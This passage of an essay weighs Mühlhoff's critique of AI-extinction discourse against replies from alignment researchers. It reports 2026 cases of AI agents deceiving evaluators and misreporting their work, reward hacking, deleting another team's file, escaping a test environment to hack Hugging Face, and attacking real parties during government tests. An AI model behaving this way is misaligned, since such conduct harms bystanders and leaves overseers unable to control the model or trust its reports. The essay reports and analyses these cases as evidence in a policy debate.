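One reply is that TESCREAL was never meant as a party programme. heise online describes it as a way of interpreting several currents of thought that people don't necessarily follow as one worldview. Even opponents can share assumptions. For example, people who dread AGI and people who are eager for it both expect it to decide humanity's future. I think this reply works for the history of AGI but not for the politics, because someone who wants governments to ban superintelligence is not helping Yarvin, even if both once read the same blogs.

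Mühlhoff's better evidence concerns money and personnel. Elon Musk owned an AI company while he ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to shrink the US administration with the help of AI. The government dissolved DOGE in July 2026, but its history shows the owner of an AI company exercising state power.

### Is "fascism" the right word?

Mühlhoff says he doesn't aim to define fascism, but he gives three features of it: rejection of democracy and equality, readiness to use violence, and the use of technology as an instrument of power. According to Mokre, in the last chapter he describes fascism as a character disposition and its political effects, not as a particular political system. The summary of Glösel's (2026) interview with him, *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger*, describes the new fascism as more a process than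 merely an ideology.

Walli objects that the book largely ignores decades of research on fascism. Mühlhoff relies on essayistic works by Umberto Eco, Paul Mason and Michela Murgia, and doesn't discuss Hannah Arendt on totalitarian power, Emilio Gentile on how fascists make politics sacred to the masses, or Roger Griffin on the desire for national rebirth. These omissions matter because Silicon Valley might not meet the criteria for fascism that he leaves out. Yarvin's corporate mini-states, for example, have little to do with the rebirth of a nation.

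Mokre thinks the three marks are too broad even to separate right-wing from left-wing movements, and points out that democratic governments also use technology as an instrument of power. Kremers adds that the word "fascism" gets its urgency from Mussolini and Hitler, so Mühlhoff can't assume it keeps that urgency when he stretches it to cover much else.

According to Kremers, Mühlhoff answers that too much is at stake, and that people with a narrow definition may recognise the early forms of fascism too late. This is a good reason to want a sensitive test, but sensitive tests produce false alarms, and he would need a way to identify them. Walli does give Mühlhoff credit for the third mark. Walli thinks that theorists of fascism have neglected technology, and that Mühlhoff's account of IBM's cooperation with the Nazi state shows why they shouldn't have.

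A reader might think "fascism" is the wrong word for Silicon Valley and still suspect, as Mühlhoff argues, that warnings of extinction make AI companies more powerful.

### Who gained from warnings in 2026

Executives' statements are poor evidence either way. In September 2026 Amodei warned in an essay that AI could knock out large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists, and he asked the US government to steer AI research. Reinboth reports in *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* that Musk, Hassabis and Altman agreed with him, but tells readers that they needn't be afraid because Amodei has other reasons for his demand. Three weeks later, n-tv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) complained that AI companies warn of the apocalypse and refuse state regulation.

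A supporter of the legitimation claim could say that companies that ask for regulation want to shape it, and that companies that oppose it want to protect their profits. Both explanations may well be true, but the claim fits whatever the companies say, so the actions of governments and courts are a more informative test.

The best evidence for the claim is the US testing framework. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Because it is voluntary, officials depend on the leading companies to cooperate, and the companies help oversee themselves. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much influence the companies have over it.

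The best evidence against this claim came the same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

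Warnings about AI don't reliably earn a company the right to manage its own technology. Anthropic's chief executive has issued them repeatedly, yet a forced withdrawal took control of the company's models away from it for 19 days. Such a withdrawal would be an expensive way to advertise, even if it suggests that the models are unusually powerful. A better defense of the legitimation claim is that licensing may help large companies in the long run, because they can afford to comply and small rivals can't. If that happens, it will be much stronger evidence for the claim than any speech by an executive.

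Opponents of the companies can use the warnings too, as Stuart Russell did in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026). He put the probability that the AI investment bubble bursts at 75%, and considered the other 25% worse in a way, because companies would then have AGI that nobody knows how to control. To show how bad that could be, he cited the industry's own estimates of the chance of extinction, which he said range from 10% to 50%.

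In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit may fail, but a judge could see an admission in the same warnings that make a company look responsible to legislators. If the case progresses, company lawyers will probably advise executives to talk less about extinction.

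## Why he rejects the usual alignment problem, and how safety researchers answer

Alignment researchers usually ask how to make an AI system do what people want. Mühlhoff thinks they are trying to align the wrong thing. He writes in the manifesto that an ambitious ethics of AI cares about value alignment "with respect to the (mostly corporate) actors building and deploying AI systems". Democracies align such actors by regulating them, so he sees alignment as a political task. According to the summary on Mühlhoff's website, AI ethics must move beyond "debates of alignment and promises of technical fixes".

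### Whose values?

Mühlhoff rejects the usual alignment problem partly because the phrase "human values" hides disagreement. When someone asks how a system should act to align with human values, he responds, "Whose values? And who's asking?"

A delivery company uses software to plan its drivers' routes. The company wants more parcels delivered per hour, the drivers want time for lunch, the customers want cheap delivery, and people who live along the route want fewer vans. All of these are human values. An engineer who calls the software aligned has taken a side, probably the company's, because the company is paying.

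Alignment can therefore succeed technically and still make things worse. Software gives the company more power over the drivers when it follows the company's instructions perfectly than when it sometimes gets them wrong. Safety researchers should take this seriously, because making AI more obedient also gives more power to whoever instructs it.

Some safety researchers do ask whose values count. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher then at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. Mühlhoff could reply that Gabriel worked for Google. But the question matters less where people's interests coincide. For example, a delivery company, its drivers and its customers all lose if the company's software deletes delivery records and then reports that everything is fine.

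His other reason is that once people call a harm a "bug", "flaw" or "glitch", they look for a technical fix and stop asking whether anyone should use the system at all. Suppose the drivers complain that the software penalises them for going to the toilet, and the company adds a four-minute allowance and closes the complaint. This improves the software, but the company still times the drivers' toilet visits.

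### Fairness research and ethics washing

Mühlhoff makes the same complaint about people who aren't concerned with extinction. Researchers who look for biases in AI systems or measure their fairness provide "a welcome (free) service to the industry", he writes, because developers should be doing this work themselves. He also argues that when a company hires philosophers to write ethics guidelines, its own developers don't have to think about ethics, and the guidelines distract from whether society should want the technology at all. He calls this "ethics washing", though he acknowledges that the philosophers often have insecure university jobs and need the money.

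This makes his position more consistent than the usual distraction claim, whose supporters tend to recommend fairness research over extinction research. Mühlhoff thinks much of fairness research is also a distraction.

Mühlhoff is too hard on measurement, though. His own book includes figures from a 2016 analysis by Larson and colleagues of how COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, performed on 7,214 people. Somebody had to measure the score's errors before anyone could build a political argument on them. The manifesto leaves room for such work, since Mühlhoff says fairness research backfires unless it confronts the connection between automated injustice and profit. By that standard, the same measurement can help the industry or its critics, depending on how people use it. The standard should apply equally to researchers who measure whether AI systems deceive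 their users.

### Motives and arguments

Mühlhoff and alignment researchers seem not to have responded to each other in print. He names none of them in the manifesto, and people in AI safety have mostly answered other critics with similar arguments. This may be partly because of his intended readers. In the book's introduction, he says he wants to engage "a sympathetic and receptive audience" rather than win over sceptics by analytic argument.

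One reply comes from Karl von Wendt, a German science-fiction novelist with a doctorate on AI, in a March 2024 interview with Reinhard Heil. Von Wendt understands why people suspect Musk and Altman of business calculation or self-importance when they warn of extinction, especially since he thinks both men do everything they can to bring the danger about. But more than 200 well-known scientists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The German commentator Sascha Lobo had called such people "useful idiots", which von Wendt considered arrogant. He would rather people discussed the arguments for and against the risk than speculated about motives.

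You can't show that a warning is false by pointing to the motives of the person giving it, but those motives matter when that person asks others to take their word for it. If Altman's opinion were the only evidence of danger, his interests would be a good reason to discount it, but those interests have no bearing on an experiment that other people can repeat.

Mühlhoff partly anticipates this reply, since he sees no point in dismissing someone's belief in an AI system's autonomous agency as "flawed". This protects him from the charge of confusing motives with evidence, but it does not settle how large the risk is.

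Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, examines the wider dispute in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thinks the two fields differ mainly in emphasis, with safety researchers concentrating on systems that could rival humanity for control and ethicists on matters such as bias, privacy and deepfakes. He expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethicists.

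Häggström thinks the crucial issue is whether the risk is real. If Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is right to call it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. But Häggström complains that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

Häggström then speculates about why ethicists dismiss it, which is more or less what von Wendt asks people not to do. He suggests, among other things, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone equally. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. The suggestion is no better an argument than saying that safety researchers have read too much science fiction.

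### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the distraction claim into a formal argument. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a critic in Mühlhoff's style would have something to say about interests here too.) Their version runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
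2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the argument's premises, since its conclusion follows from them. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the worry about AI and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, reaching $25.2 billion. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, but usually by playing down the risks. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted more discussion of AI's dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

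Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument "lacks empirical support". They concede some distraction is possible, because priorities can conflict. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the risk.

Their analysis works well against the argument they reconstruct, but Mühlhoff's argument is somewhat different. He thinks people overlook scoring systems because they picture AI as a mind inside a machine. This is not one of the four effects, and the survey experiments on public concern don't address it either.

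The bill that Newsom vetoed is a bigger problem for Mühlhoff. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped draft it, and that it would have introduced an oversight board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability for large technology companies. They criticise its alarmist framing. Even so, people who feared extinction were trying to regulate the industry through a democratic legislature, as Mühlhoff recommends. Newsom's objections included the burden on California's AI companies.

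### Could a well-regulated company lose control?

Von Wendt compares alignment to having a house built. The client has to explain exactly what they want, which is hard. The builder may want to do as little work as possible for the money. The client has to check the result, and some defects appear only years later. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Von Wendt thinks it is worse with AI, because people understand an AI system less well than they understand a builder, and they can't take it to court.

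Mühlhoff's problem has the same structure, with the public as the client and the AI company as the builder. The company becomes a client itself when it gives a task to an AI system. Mühlhoff worries about whether the company serves the public, and alignment researchers worry about whether the system does what the company wants. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a public-spirited company that obeys every law could still build a system it can't control, and a company with perfect control over its systems could use them against the public.

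In 2026, companies were visibly struggling to control their AI systems. In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). This fits the existential risk argument that making a system more capable doesn't correct its aims.

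In December the security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

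| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates may not carry over to real work, because real tasks can offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. If they did, a business that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would get about 80 cheats from the best model and 6,280 from the worst.

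A deleted file is far less serious than human extinction, and the results support only the claim that training can produce systems that pursue something other than what their makers wanted. There is some reason to think that small failures can lead to larger ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

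The results also make it hard to dismiss alignment as a problem of an imagined future. Mühlhoff gives priority to what AI does to people now, and some agents already exceed their instructions.

### What Mühlhoff could answer

Mühlhoff could say that these cases are about what companies choose to release. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by its own standard and could lower that standard if a competitor gets ahead. Other companies released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. He might add that researchers can measure the cheating, but keeping such models off the market requires a regulator.

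This is a good answer about release, but some of the trouble happened during testing. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had decided to release them there. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body, so the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation.

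The manifesto contains a better answer. Mühlhoff wants the public to decide whether companies may "create/design/apply" a technology, which would cover testing as well as release. He also writes that a technology "creates its own objectives and realities" and is not just a tool whose owner controls what it does. An alignment researcher could say the same, but Mühlhoff means that people keep finding new uses for a technology beyond its original purpose. He still concludes that responsibility extends to effects nobody foresaw, and that principle could easily be extended to hold companies responsible for what their agents do without permission.

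He might also object to words such as "lied" and "cheated", which make software sound like a person. That objection applies fairly to some of the research. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers they reviewed connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. But changing the words would not remove the problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Even if one says instead that the programs broke the rules of the test and then produced false statements about it, someone still has to find out why.

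The regulation Mühlhoff wants would increase the need for the alignment research he wants ethics to move beyond. As Heil explains in the interview, the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose large systemic risks to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Somebody has to know how to carry out those evaluations, and von Wendt doubted that the law would achieve much because people understand too little about how such models work. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point against the view that correcting human failings such as greed and carelessness would be enough. They argue that people may have to study disaster scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

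### AlgorithmWatch and possible common ground

AlgorithmWatch takes a position between the two camps. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They have three main objections to the usual debate:

- People treat AGI as inevitable, so they discuss how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it.
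- Probabilities of an AI catastrophe look scientific but are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin flip.
- Preventing extinction seems a neutral goal because almost everyone shares it, but calculations built around it neglect things that are hard to count, such as dignity and justice.

Loi and colleagues think genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations dominate, because the enormous number of future people will outweigh any present harm. Häggström still considers the longtermist argument valid, but he has become less keen to use it in public because it is simpler to say that AI could kill people alive today within years. This partly meets their objection, since present harms are much more likely to count when the calculation leaves out trillions of future people.

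AlgorithmWatch's claim about funding is weaker. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that research on long-term existential risk takes up a substantial portion of alignment funding, but their evidence is job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. Adverts show whom a company wanted to hire that month, but they don't show how it divides its budget.

They also describe how present harms could lead to existential ones. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could fail to coordinate, which may leave governments unable to deal with an existential threat. If this is right, safety researchers have their own reasons to care about the courts and civil rights.

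AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, and both camps could support a broader version. If a city wanted an AI agent to process housing benefit claims, independent testers would first check whether it rejects some groups unfairly and whether it exceeds its permissions when doing so improves its score. Once in use, the system would record every action in a log that neither the agent nor the supplier could alter. A tenant could use the log to appeal against a refusal, and a safety researcher could search it for actions missing from the agent's reports. The supplier would have to report serious failures to a public authority, and the law would protect employees who reported them before the supplier did.

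Mühlhoff and von Wendt would find it harder to keep agreeing on whether to build general-purpose AI at all. Von Wendt supports a moratorium and would put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mühlhoff could support a moratorium too, since he wants political communities to ask whether they should want general-purpose AI. Häggström hopes for such an alliance against people who want AI companies to race ahead with little regulation. But von Wendt wants to stop only until people understand general AI better and know how to control it. If researchers managed that, he would lose his main reason for a moratorium, while Mühlhoff would still object to the power of the companies that own the technology.
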